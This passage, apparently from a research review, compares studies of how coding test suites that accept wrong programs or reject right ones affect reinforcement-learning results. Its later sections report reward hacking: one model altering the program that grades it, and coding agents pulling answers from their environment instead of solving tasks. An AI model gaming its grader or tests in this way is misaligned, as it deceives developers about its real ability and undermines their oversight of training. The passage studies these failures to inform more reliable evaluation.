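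False acceptances were also common. At least 26% of the distinct programs that passed on the audited tasks broke existing behaviour. The added tests covered 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false acceptances. Rewards on those tasks fell by 13 points, almost entirely because the stricter tests rejected the kind of programs the model would have written without them. Benchmark scores did not change detectably. Zhang and colleagues note that the benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong programs, so the scores could not show whether the model had become more careful.

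*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit from stricter tests. The researchers started with 17,861 tasks that passed the usual before-and-after check. An AI agent wrote plausible but wrong patches for these tasks, and at least one passed the tests on 5,351 of them (30%). The researchers strengthened most of the test suites for those 5,351 tasks, and required every new test to accept the reference solution and follow from the issue or established behaviour.

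They then trained Qwen3.5-4B twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original suites and once with the strengthened ones. The model trained on the strengthened suites did better on SWE-bench Verified at every point of comparison. It scored 59.1% after 200 steps, while the other model never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. As in the MBPP experiment, the weaker tests made progress look greater than it was. By step 250, the model trained on the original suites appeared to have mastered 41% of its tasks, compared with 29% for the other model.

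Each result comes from a single run. The training system stopped using a task once all eight attempts passed, so false acceptances made it drop tasks that the model had not learned. Strengthening the tests may have helped partly by keeping those tasks in use longer, so the benefit might be smaller in a system that never drops tasks.

### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than their main results suggest, because they involve different kinds of error. Random errors mostly slow learning. Systematically accepting incorrect code can stop or reverse learning if one habit of the model triggers the error on many tasks. Errors in real test suites are persistent but often specific to one task, so a model can keep making a particular mistake without learning a trick that works across tasks.

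The effects found in the three studies of false acceptances in real suites may even be consistent in size. The *Arctic-SWE* model solved 47.4% of the benchmark tasks before training. It gained at most about 8 points with the weak suites and nearly 12 with the strong ones, so the gain was around 30% smaller with the weak suites. A 30% loss in the MBPP experiment would be about 0.6 points, which is within that experiment's interval. The MBPP loss should be even smaller, because the preliminary check flagged under a third of the suites, whereas every suite in the *Arctic-SWE* comparison was known to accept a wrong program.

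The SWE-Gym study lasted only 80 steps, and its added tests covered 28% of its tasks. If the effect scaled with coverage, the 3.6-point difference in *Arctic-SWE* would shrink to one point, too little to detect with three runs. This comparison is rough because the models and benchmarks differ, but it shows that the two results near zero are not good evidence that false acceptances are harmless.

The harm from false rejections also depends on how long models are trained. In the SWE-Gym study, models trained on the original and audited tasks did about equally well on 100 development tasks until step 40. By step 80, the models trained on the original tasks had fallen from a peak of 52.5% to 48.0%, while those trained on the audited tasks scored 53.0%.

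### Whether reward hacking spreads

Coding scores may also fail to show a different kind of harm. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that a model that learns to hack its rewards can also start to act against its developers' intentions outside the task. Zhang cites this result and notes that the wrong MBPP programs lacked the cheating through which the misbehaviour spreads. They looked like honest attempts that happened to pass. The MBPP experiment therefore doesn't contradict the Anthropic finding, and it didn't test for misbehaviour outside the task.

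Small models can learn to cheat when their environment makes it possible. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi list, Phi-4-mini could alter the program that graded it. It ended up hacking its reward in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the tasks. So model size alone does not explain why Zhang saw no growth. The MBPP models could only benefit from gaps in the tests, and the gaps they found already let their ordinary mistakes pass.

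Coding agents have more opportunities to find answers, because they can explore their working environment. Liu and colleagues found that a larger Qwen model obtained the answer from its surroundings in 19 of 60 benchmark attempts under default settings. Its success rate fell from 65% to 50% when the researchers closed off those sources. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, reports that nearly every frontier model tested tried to recover the answer on hard problems, even when it was unavailable, and argues that the models learned to do this in training environments that leaked answers. That explanation is plausible, but Gui did not test it by training models with and without such leaks.

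A reviewer who finds that a suite accepts wrong programs should also ask whether a model would pass it through an ordinary mistake or a deliberate trick. Accepting ordinary mistakes mainly makes the model somewhat less capable and inflates its training score. If passing takes a deliberate trick, the model may learn to use tricks in other work too, and a good average score on held-out coding tasks would not rule that out.
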